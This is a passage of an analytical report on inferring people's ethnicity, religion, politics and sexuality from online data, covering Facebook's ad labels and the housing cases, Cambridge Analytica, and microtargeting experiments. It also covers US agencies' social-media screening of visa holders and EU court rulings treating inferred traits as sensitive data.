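The Zurich team guessed people's traits to choose an argument for each person. Facebook had already been guessing traits for years, on a far larger scale, to sell advertisements. Its labels came mainly from the pages people liked, the advertisements they clicked on and the websites they visited. Text was apparently a small input. González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, collected the explanations that Facebook gave users for labels on subjects such as religion, politics and health. Facebook attributed 81% of these labels to a Like, 16% to a click on an advertisement, and only 0.3% to comments, posts, shares or reactions.

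### What Likes give away

The best-known test of inference from Likes is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used data from 58,466 Americans who had installed myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests, and had shared their profiles and Likes. The mean number of Likes per person was 170, and the median was 68.

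The researchers represented each person as a row of 55,814 numbers, one for each thing in the data that people could like, with a 1 if the person had liked it and a 0 if not. Nearly every number was 0, so they compressed each row into 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, which finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together and measures how closely each person matches each set. Logistic regression then weighted these 100 numbers, much as it weights word counts.

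| Groups to separate | Source of the labels | Users with a label | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or White | Researchers' judgement of profile pictures | 7,000 | 0.95 |
| Democrat or Republican | Users' profiles | 9,752 | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Users' profiles | 18,833 | 0.82 |

Kosinski and colleagues write that they correctly classified African Americans and White Americans "in 95% of cases", but the figure is an AUC, not an accuracy rate.

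The figure for race is probably also too high for users in general. The labels come from photographs, and the comparison leaves out the 13% of users the researchers placed in neither group. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's text classifier also scored better on accounts labelled by annotators than on people who had stated their race. For party, the paper refers to liberals and conservatives in its methods but to Democrats and Republicans in its results. Either way, these users had filled in a field for their politics, so they resemble the declared partisans whom Cohen and Ruths found easier to classify.

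The religion sample was 90% Christian. An AUC of 0.82 typically allows a recall of about 0.74 with a false-positive rate of about 0.26. At those rates, about a quarter of the people the model labelled Muslim would have been Muslim.

The Likes that helped the model predict a trait were often only indirectly related to it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular Likes that were slightly more common among gay users, such as "Britney Spears". Kosinski and colleagues conclude that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough to hide a user's orientation. They also warn that a wrong prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life.

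### Facebook's own labels

In November 2014, according to The Washington Times (2016), Facebook began letting advertisers choose an audience by "ethnic affinity". The categories were African American, Asian American and Hispanic, with none for White users. As ProPublica reported, Facebook assigned the affinity from the pages and posts a person had liked or engaged with, without asking people their race, and a company manager said it was not the same as race. However, the advertising menu listed it under "Demographics". Facebook later renamed it "multicultural affinity".

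Facebook assigned political labels in a similar way. Jeremy Merrill explained in *Liberal, Moderate or Conservative?* (2016) that it used the politics people gave in their profile or, if they gave none, guessed from the pages they liked. Liking even a non-political page made a liberal label more likely if most of the page's fans who stated their politics were liberal.

For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019) asked a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to open the page listing their labels and answer questions about it. Of these users, 74% had not known the list existed, and about half were uncomfortable with it.

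Facebook had given a political label to 51% of the people surveyed by Pew Research Center (2019), and 73% of those people called it accurate, with 42% choosing "somewhat accurately" and 31% "very accurately". Self-described moderates were the most likely to call their label inaccurate, at 36%, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. The classifiers trained on tweets also did worst near the political centre. The 73% is not comparable with the classifiers' accuracy, though, because people who have just read a label may accept one they would not have chosen.

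Facebook had assigned a multicultural affinity to 21% of users. Of these, 60% said they felt a strong affinity with the group, and 57% said they belonged to it. The labels therefore had a precision of 57% for group membership, and Facebook had placed about 12% of all users in a group they belonged to. African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans make up about a third of American adults. If they made up the same share of Facebook users, the labels had a recall of roughly 35%. These estimates are rough because about 200 people in the sample had such a label.

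### Interests that are not traits

One of the Spanish researchers saw an advertisement on Facebook inviting him to "connect with the gay community". He had never stated his orientation there, but his list of interests included "Homosexuality". To measure how common such labels were, González Cabañas and colleagues used data from 4,577 people who had installed their browser extension, which records the interests Facebook assigns. Facebook had assigned these people 126,192 different interests. A program picked out 4,452 that might be sensitive, and twelve privacy researchers then voted on them, with five votes for each interest. They judged 2,092 to concern politics, religion, health, sexuality or ethnicity.

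The researchers then used Facebook's tool for advertisers and found that 73% of users in the European Union, or about 40% of the EU's population, had at least one of the 500 most common sensitive interests. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up covering 197 countries, found that 67% of users had a sensitive interest. The share in the EU had fallen by only about one percentage point since January 2018, although European law had tightened in that time.

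These figures show how many people Facebook had labelled, but give little indication of how many labels were right. In Poland, 2.4% of users, or about 1% of the population, had the interest "Islam", but at most about 0.1% of Poles are Muslim. Even if every Muslim in Poland had the label, about 90% of the people with it would not have been Muslim. In Africa, 11% of users had the interest "Judaism", far more than the continent's tiny Jewish population could explain. Many were presumably Christians who liked pages about the Old Testament.

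A wrong label can still do harm. In Saudi Arabia, where gay people can face the death penalty, 2.1% of Facebook users had the interest "Homosexuality". Facebook does not give advertisers the names of people with a label, but an advertiser can target only that label and then knows that everyone who clicks has it. The advertiser can identify these people if its website gets them to enter their names. González Cabañas and colleagues estimate that this could cost as little as €0.015 per person. They tested the first step by spending €35 on advertisements aimed at interests such as Islam, communism and homosexuality, which reached 26,458 people in four countries.

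### The housing case

In October 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. It excluded everyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity, and Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. American law has banned housing advertisements that express a racial preference since 1968. ProPublica's advertisement was placed in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer a home. The test showed that Facebook's checks would not have stopped a landlord from excluding the same groups, but not that any landlord had done so.

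Within two weeks, Facebook said it would no longer let advertisers use ethnicity as a filter for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year later, reporters bought housing advertisements that again excluded African Americans, and Facebook approved those too. The Markup (2021) describes the company's changes over these years as piecemeal. In March 2019, Facebook settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, and agreed to remove discriminatory options for housing, employment and credit advertisements (ACLU, 2019).

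The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination the same month. HUD (2019) alleged that advertisers could exclude people whom Facebook classified as non-Christian, born outside the United States or interested in Hispanic culture, and that they could exclude neighbourhoods by drawing a red line around them on a map. Tech Policy Press quotes other categories from the later court complaint, including "Hijab Fashion". An advertiser who excluded that interest would exclude mostly Muslim women without choosing a religion.

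HUD also alleged that, even if a landlord excluded nobody, Facebook's own software would sort users into groups resembling race or religion when selecting who would see the advertisement.

### How someone misses an advertisement

To see how that could happen, consider Facebook's auction. Whenever a space opens on someone's screen, the advertisements aimed at that person compete for it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule that decides the winner:

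total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's software predicts it from past behaviour. In an invented example, a landlord's advertisement has a bid of 20 and a quality score of 0.1, and a shoe advertisement has a total value of 0.5 for everyone. The software estimates a 3% chance that Ana will click on the landlord's advertisement and a 1% chance that Ben will.

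- Ana: 20 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.7, so she sees the flat.
- Ben: 20 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.3, so he sees the shoes.

Ben's estimated chance of clicking may be low because people with similar Likes seldom clicked on housing advertisements before. If earlier landlords had excluded many of those people, they had little opportunity to click. Nobody has entered Ben's race anywhere, but if his Likes are typical of African Americans, the effect is much the same as if a landlord had excluded that ethnic affinity. Because he doesn't see the flat advertised, his behaviour also provides little evidence that the estimate is wrong.

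Ben has no reason to complain either, because he just sees an advertisement for shoes, as he does on most days. Someone whom a landlord turns away at least knows about the flat and can ask another applicant how they were treated. Finding out what happened to Ben would take an experiment with paired advertisements or access to Facebook's records. A label can therefore exclude people who never see it, including people it wrongly places in the group.

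### What the settlement changed

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement the same day, so no court ruled on whether Meta had discriminated. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. It also agreed to stop offering them a tool that found users similar to their existing customers.

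The most novel part concerned the auction, for which Meta built the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those who could have seen it. The variance is the share of showings that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of an advertisement's showings go to women, the variance is 10%. When the variance is too high, the system changes the bids to reach more people from the underrepresented group. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of them by gender and 81.0% by race. Meta has since voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

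To measure variance by race, Meta has to infer users' race, which it does from their surname and postal code. Dasanaike found this older method less accurate than language models. The part of the system that changes the bids does not receive any individual's race. Meta has been accused of sorting people by inferred traits, and inferring race to check that it isn't doing so is a legitimate use, though errors in the inferences carry over into the check.

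Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without the system. It did reduce the variance, but each person reached cost more, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticise the terms of the settlement:

- Meta counts showings rather than people, so it can improve the figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few users.
- It can also meet the target by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, which gives nobody else a better chance.

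The outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, had no access to internal data and recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* lists five reports by the end of 2024. The department announced in 2023 that court oversight under the agreement would last until 27 June 2026.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious in 2018 for using Facebook data to profile American voters. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who in 2014 paid people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the app might have taken data on up to 87 million people. For most of them, this meant their public profile, Likes, birthday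 and current city. The app collected posts and messages from only a small number of users.

Kogan used the test answers as labels and the Likes as features, as Kosinski and colleagues had. He then predicted the personality of friends who had never taken the test, and supplied scores that the company could match with voter records. The scores covered five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kosinski and colleagues had found such predictions to be weak. Their best correlation between predicted and tested scores was 0.43, for openness, so Likes accounted for about 18% of the variation. For three of the five traits, the correlation was 0.30 or less, so Likes accounted for at most 9%.

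After a three-year investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) told a parliamentary committee that Cambridge Analytica's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company had advertised 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. ITPro reported the findings under the headline *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, but the ICO had tested the accuracy of the predictions, not their effect on voters. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, called the methods "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology" (quoted in International Institute of Communications, 2020).

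The Institute also reports that there was no evidence of misused data in the Brexit campaign or the American election. This does not clear the way the data were collected, for which the regulator had fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018. The account may also be incomplete. At a later House of Commons hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan told Denham that her letter might be undermined by documents that Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, had published since.

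### Does a tailored message persuade better?

Weak predictions could still be worth using if matching a message to someone's personality makes it much more effective. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), using Facebook advertisements that reached 3.5 million people. They chose audiences by Likes typical of, for example, extraverts or introverts, and wrote a version of the advertisement for each. Matched versions brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

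Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's auction had chosen who within each audience saw each version of the ad, so the groups were not random. The software may have found likely buyers more easily for some versions than for others. Responses to shopping ads are also a poor guide to responses to political ads, because people have firmer opinions about politics.

A campaign that doesn't target would presumably send everyone its best message, so the fairest test of targeting is against that message. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison, using one experiment to learn which message worked best for which kind of person and another to test the resulting choices. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting beat the alternatives, including the single best message,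 by an average of 70% or more. But most of the advantage came from one of two policies, and targeting by more than one trait brought no further gain, so knowing someone's party, for instance, might be as useful as having a detailed profile.

Language models can write a new message for each person, which removes the need to choose from a fixed set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the traits that participants had just reported and had it write them messages about one of four political issues. Among the 8,587 participants, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that tailoring helped.

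Personalisation may have more effect in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job and party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, its lead over humans was not statistically significant. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. The larger experiment is better evidence of the size of the effect, and its result is consistent with the tiny gain in the Zurich experiment.

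Nearly all the participants in the experiments with language models had stated their traits, whereas a campaign that infers them will send some people the wrong message. If a fitting message gained one percentage point and an ill-fitting one lost one, labels that were right 73% of the time, as Facebook's political labels were by users' own judgement, would gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points on average. That could matter in a very close election, but the evidence suggests that a campaign gains more from finding one good message than from profiling its audience. This doesn't apply to exclusion, because a landlord who hides a flat from a group doesn't have to persuade anyone.

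### What Meta allows now

Facebook withdrew the multicultural affinity categories in August 2020. In January 2022 Meta removed thousands of other ad-targeting options on subjects that people might find sensitive, including health, sexual orientation, religion and politics. Its examples included "Lung cancer awareness", "Same-sex marriage", "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays". Meta said that these interests reflected how people had interacted with content and not their personal attributes. That was an accurate description of the method, but advertisers had still been able to reach people through those interests. Removing an option also doesn't stop the ad auction from learning that people with certain Likes seldom click on a certain kind of advertisement.

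In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership to show advertisements.

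These exclusions depend on the subject of a conversation, but a conversation about something else can also reveal a trait. A question about when a mosque opens is clearly about religion, while a request for a halal chicken recipe could just as well count as cooking. An interest in halal cooking would single out much the same people as the old interest in Islam. Meta's announcement did not explain how it classifies such requests.

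## United States agencies screening posts for political views

Since January 2025, US agencies have searched the social-media posts of foreign students, workers and green-card applicants for political views they object to, and officials have said that AI helps them do it. An immigration officer who decides that a post reveals such a view can refuse the writer a visa, or start a process that ends in arrest and deportation.

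Many of the details come from lawsuits. In October 2025 three unions, including the United Auto Workers (UAW), which has about 120,000 members in higher education, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) presents only one side, but it quotes internal cables and officials' sworn testimony, which are better evidence than the unions' own allegations.

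### What applicants must show

On his first day in office, President Trump ordered officials to make sure that foreigners living in the United States "do not bear hostile attitudes" towards its citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. Nine days later, he issued a second order, on antisemitism. Secretary of State Marco Rubio passed on both orders in a series of cables to consular officers, who decide on visas.

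On 25 March 2025 Rubio told officers to check the social media of three kinds of people applying for student and exchange visas:

- those who, officers had reason to believe, had openly advocated for a terrorist organisation;
- those whose student record had been terminated since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023;
- anyone who had been in the United States on such a visa between that day and 31 August 2024.

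People could be in the last group without having posted anything. Studying in America during the year of the Gaza protests served as a proxy for supporting them, although many of these students presumably took no part.

In May Rubio started a pilot scheme for everyone travelling to Harvard, including guest speakers. He told officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence, "may be reflective of evasiveness". In June he extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants, who had to set their profiles to "public". Officers were to look for signs of political activism even if it did not make the applicant legally ineligible. In December the State Department added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families.

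US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides on green cards, work permits and citizenship, completed 12,502 checks of its own for "anti-American ideologies" in the 2025 fiscal year. In February 2026 the White House approved a plan to make applicants list every social media account they had used in the past five years. The plan would affect about 3.47 million people a year, including US citizens who sponsor an applicant. According to a New York Times report that UAW cites, the examples in USCIS training materials of posts that should weigh heavily against granting a green card include a map of Israel with the name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine", and the sentence "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

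### Who reads the posts

The best-known claim about AI comes from unnamed officials cited in Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025). It describes a programme called "Catch and Revoke", in which AI would help to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The officials did not explain how the software would recognise support for Hamas. They also said they had examined 100,000 people in the student database, but that was a search for arrests and suspensions, which does not require analysing posts.

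In March 2025 Rubio refused to explain how his department identified people, saying "we're looking for more people". He publicly named the programme the following month. *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, puts the number of visas revoked that spring at about 300. The figure does not separate people found by software from people reported by someone.

In July 2025, officials testified about a process that relied on human readers. The case was *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of DHS, had formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts. The agency's leaders gave the team thousands of names, and the analysts looked up what each person had said online and wrote reports. The State Department then decided whether to revoke a visa. According to Bloomberg Government's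 *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*, the government relied on tips from two pro-Israel groups, Canary Mission and Betar.

In these cases, the analysts had a person's name before they looked at any posts. One of their reports concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

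Software may have played a larger part since then. In April 2025 NBC News reported that a DHS task force was using data tools to search the social media histories of about 1.5 million foreign students. In August the State Department said it was continuously vetting all 55 million US visa holders. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the status of that review as "reported" in *Reported DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations*.

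By a rough calculation, the agencies could check applicants by hand if they were willing to pay for it, but they would need software to watch every visa holder. Staab and colleagues took about 13 minutes to label one Reddit profile. At that speed, about 380 people working full time could read the posts of all 3.47 million USCIS applicants in a year. Reading the posts of 55 million visa holders just once in a year would take about 6,000 people, and continuous vetting means doing it repeatedly.

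The agencies have bought the software. The unions list contracts from public spending records, along with what sellers, agencies and journalists have said about each product.

| Product | Buyer | What it is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | State Department ($48,500) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE ($90,354) | Collect data from more than 100 social networks |
| Skopenow | State Department ($513,251) | Pick out a person's posts by keyword |
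| ONYX | ICE ($4.2 million) | Detect keywords, track emotion in a person's posts and assign a level of risk |
| Tangles | ICE ($2.3 million) | Score the sentiment of a person's posts and put accounts on a watch list |
| Zignal Labs | ICE (five-year licence) | Analyse 8 billion posts a day with machine learning |

The first two products mainly collect and search, while the other three also classify. A contract proves that an agency bought access, but not that anyone used the product to look for opinions. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate. Some of the contracts are small, such as the State Department's SocialNet renewal, which cost less than many analysts earn in a year. That suggests the tool was meant for a few investigators rather than for scanning millions of accounts.

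*Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a 2025 ICE request for contractors to monitor "social media sentiment (i.e., positive, neutral, and negative)". In October 2025 ICE also sought companies to run two new teams of analysts who would search social media for people to arrest, and asked how the companies would use AI. ICE's list of sites included Google+, which had closed in 2019.

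### From a post to a judgement

A screening tool has to get from a string of words to a conclusion about a person's views. Suppose an agency wants to find critics of ICE. It searches for posts that contain "ICE", and a sentiment classifier scores the tone of each as positive, neutral or negative. The tool flags every post that contains the word and sounds negative. Here are five invented posts:

| Post | Contains "ICE" | Tone score | Flagged | Critical of ICE |
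|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ICE agents are a disgrace." | Yes | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| "Oh great, ICE at the bus stop again. Just what we needed." | Yes | Positive | No | Yes |
| "'ICE agents are a disgrace,' the mayor told reporters." | Yes | Negative | Yes | No |
| "Terrible ice on Elm Street this morning." | Yes | Negative | Yes | No |
| "Otra vez la migra en la parada. Qué vergüenza." | No | Not scored | No | Yes |

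The tool flags three people, only one of whom has criticised ICE. Another was reporting what the mayor said, and the third was worried about the road. The tool also misses two of the three critics. One was sarcastic and used cheerful words, and the other, a Spanish speaker, called the agents "la migra", a slang term the search did not include.

A large language model would probably classify all five correctly, but it would still struggle when the meaning depends on something outside the text. An ironic reply may make sense only next to the post it answers, and a like has no words. Arabic speakers use "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", for civilians killed in an air raid as well as for fighters, so a translated message of condolence can look like praise for an armed group. UAW and the other unions allege that automated tools miss such nuances. They also allege "on information and belief"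 (the legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved) that the tools therefore flag more lawful speech than human readers would.

Someone who has read a post correctly still has to decide whether the view in it counts as hostility or as support for terrorism. John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, testified that support for a terrorist organisation could include calling Israel an "apartheid state" or demanding an arms embargo against it. He said he could not remember "a concrete piece of guidance" on what counts as antisemitism.

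Without a clear definition, two officers may judge the same post differently. A classifier trained on their decisions would have the usual weakness of perceived labels, which record the officers' judgments and may misstate the poster's views. If the officers counted every call for an arms embargo as support for terrorism, a classifier that did the same would be rated accurate.

The numbers of checks that USCIS has announced do not show how often a check misjudged someone. As in the search for a small religious minority, even a low error rate can affect many people. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the 55 million visa holders would flag 550,000 people.

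Human review does not necessarily correct such mistakes. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, worried that the department might punish Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, without evidence of antisemitism or support for a terrorist organisation. The department revoked her visa anyway, and DHS detained her. Armstrong warned that Mohsen Mahdawi, a student at Columbia University, might argue that the government was punishing him for protected speech. Agents arrested Mahdawi at his citizenship interview. By February 2026 immigration judges had ended both deportation cases because DHS had not proved it had grounds to deport them.

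### The government's case

Officials defend the screening partly by saying that the posts are public. One official told Axios that a department that takes national security seriously would be negligent to ignore public information about visa applicants, and Armstrong called applicants' social media "a goldmine of information". The argument is reasonable for posts that applicants chose to make public, since few people would want a consular officer to overlook a public threat of violence. But it doesn't justify reading posts from private accounts, which the State Department also tells applicants to open.

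The law also gives officials considerable discretion. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, they can refuse entry to someone who "endorses or espouses terrorist activity". The Secretary of State can also make a foreigner deportable by finding, on reasonable grounds, that the person's presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. The State Department's manual allows officials to revoke a visa on suspicion alone that the holder is ineligible. This argument is strongest for applicants abroad and much weaker for a green-card holder who has lived in the country for years.

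Rubio has also said that he is acting against behaviour, such as vandalising universities, harassing students and taking over buildings. If so, posts would matter only as evidence of what someone had done, but some known cases do not fit this description. The analysts' conclusion about Khan Suri concerned his posts. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over their comments on the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and published examples of the comments.

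### The lawsuits

*AAUP v. Rubio* is the lawsuit that has gone furthest. On 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreigners for deportation because they supported Palestinians and criticised Israel. AP's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025) reports that he also found the policy "arbitrary or capricious" because it reversed earlier policy without a reasoned explanation. Young wrote that the limits on free speech "are the same for both citizens and non-citizens alike".

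According to Bloomberg Government, Young concluded that officials had targeted a handful of people for speaking out and had avoided a policy of deporting everyone with pro-Palestinian views, which could have caused an outcry. This fits the testimony about the Tiger Team better than it fits the idea of software that catches everybody. But a few well-publicised arrests can frighten many people, and Young found that the policy was meant to discourage pro-Palestinian speech.

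In January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the AAUP and the Middle East Studies Association, another plaintiff, a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status. An appeals court has suspended this protection for now, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the case for the professors.

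If a court order protected only the associations' members, the associations would have to give the government their membership lists so that officials knew whom it covered, as ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* explains. To be protected, a scholar who feared being singled out would have to appear on a list of members of an organisation that sued the government. The ACLU of Maine therefore wants the courts to block the policy for everyone.

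The government has appealed. In their reply (AAUP, 2026), the professors argue that immigration law does not prevent the courts from hearing the case and that foreigners keep their right to political speech even when they face deportation. Both sides have filed their written arguments, but the appeals court has not yet set a hearing date.

The unions' lawsuit challenges the surveillance as well as the arrests. The unions want the court to stop the agencies from searching for opinions and from using what they have already collected. The U.S. Government (2026) replied that such an order would violate three provisions by interfering with the administration of the immigration laws. It also denied that the unions had standing, meaning a concrete injury that allows someone to sue. An injury from being watched is harder to show than one from being arrested. The unions named several injuries in a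 brief published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that represents them: viewpoint discrimination, threats, demands for access to accounts, and the loss of speech that they have a right to hear.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York refused to dismiss the case, as EFF (2026) reported, so the unions can go on with it. He has not ruled that the surveillance is unlawful. The government filed its answer to the complaint on 30 October. The unions may now be able to get evidence on how much of the screening is done by software, which is still the least certain part of the public record.

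In July 2026 another court temporarily blocked a State Department policy on people who study or moderate online content, as a likely violation of the First Amendment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). Since May 2025 the department had told consular officers to look for applicants who had done work that the administration regards as censorship, and that December it began to use the policy against permanent residents too. In *CITR v. Rubio* (2026) the judge observed that "One person's content moderation, in the end, is another's censorship". Officers who label applicants' work have to decide what counts as censorship, and people disagree about that.

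### People who stop posting

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment stops people from saying things they have a right to say. UAW and the other unions report that members have deleted accounts and old posts, left leadership positions, avoided union elections and stayed away from protests. Some people decided not to join a union. US citizens have also become more careful because they fear drawing attention to foreign relatives and colleagues. The professors' case contains similar accounts of scholars who withdrew from conferences.

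These accounts come from organisations that need to show harm to win their lawsuits, and people who stay silent for other reasons would not appear in them. They are good evidence that some people have stopped speaking, but not of what share of foreign students or workers has done so. To measure that share, researchers would need to survey people the plaintiffs didn't choose, or compare how much the same people posted before and after March 2025. Even then, they would have to separate fear of surveillance from fading interest in the protests.

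The fear makes sense given the rules. A student cannot know which words a tool or an officer looks for, and the examples officials have given include ordinary political criticism. Staying off social media isn't clearly safe, because Rubio told officers that a missing or private account might be a sign of evasiveness. The safest account would be a public one full of harmless, nonpolitical posts. The effect doesn't depend on how well the software works, as long as people believe someone is using it. USCIS encouraged that belief in April 2025 with a post that began "EVERYONE should be on notice" and said that its vetting "never stops".

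Governments have monitored political speech without this technology, and on more than one side of politics. Abed Ayoub, who leads the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, told Axios that the blueprint for "Catch and Revoke" was Operation Boulder, a 1972 programme in which the Nixon administration spied on pro-Palestinian groups. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US Postal Service used AI tools in 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed anti-lockdown protests.

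That group wants Congress to forbid any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyse the sentiment of posts by whole populations. The ban would cover a continuous scan of millions of visa holders. It would probably not have helped Khan Suri, whose case began with his name on a list and a report by analysts. To protect people like him, a law would have to limit which opinions officials may hold against someone, whether a program or a person finds those opinions.

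## When the law treats an inferred trait as sensitive data

Lithuania used to require the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online. Declarations had to name the person's spouse or partner. The director of an environmental organisation, known in the court papers as OT, didn't file one. In 2018 the commission found that he had broken the law. He sued, arguing that publication would violate his privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

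Since OT never filed, nobody had published his spouse's name. But a court in Vilnius had to consider what would have happened if he had, and it noted that a published name can show that someone lives with a partner of the same sex. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether such a name is sensitive data.

### From a name to a trait

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing special-category data. Processing includes collecting, storing, combining and publishing. The prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone, but it does not list ordinary details such as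 a spouse's name.

In August 2022 the CJEU (2022) ruled that publishing the name would nevertheless count as processing special-category data, because readers could work out a person's sexual orientation from it by "comparison or deduction". Article 9 covers data "revealing" religion but data "concerning" sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits a clue that needs interpreting, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link, so the text could have protected religion against deduction but not sexual orientation. The court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would weaken the protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

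The formal ruling mentions only sexual orientation and publication by a public authority, but its reasoning is broader and applies most easily to the traits in this report. The law lists ethnicity, religion and politics after the word "revealing", so even the narrower reading would have covered data that reveal them indirectly.

### Uncertain and wrong guesses

A husband's name on a man's declaration leaves little doubt about his sexual orientation, whereas most classifiers produce weak evidence. In a German case about a pharmacist who sold medicines on an online platform, the CJEU (2024) ruled that an order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer might have bought it for someone else. A certain probability that the medicine was for the customer is enough. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024)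 calls this a "probabilities test", but the court did not say how high the probability must be. Most people who order a medicine probably intend to take it themselves. In a population that is 1% Muslim, however, only 2.6% of the people the American tweet classifier flagged as Muslim would be Muslim, and nobody knows whether the court would consider that probability sufficient.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023, the CJEU held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies if the data allow sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not that information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The case concerned Meta's practice of recording which other websites and apps Facebook users visited and linking the visits to their accounts. Germany's competition authority had objected to this practice in 2019.

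In December 2025, judges reached the same result for a false claim about an individual. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The law professor Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the judges treated the claim as sensitive data about her sex life even though it was untrue.

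A wrong guess is therefore covered, for good reasons. If only correct guesses counted, a company would have to find out everyone's real religion to know whether it had broken the law. In the American example, nearly everyone on the list would be wrongly labelled, and someone who used it to harm Muslims would harm the mislabelled people too. The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but this right is awkward to use for a guessed trait, because a person who says they are not Muslim may have to say what they are. They can avoid this by asking the company to delete the label.

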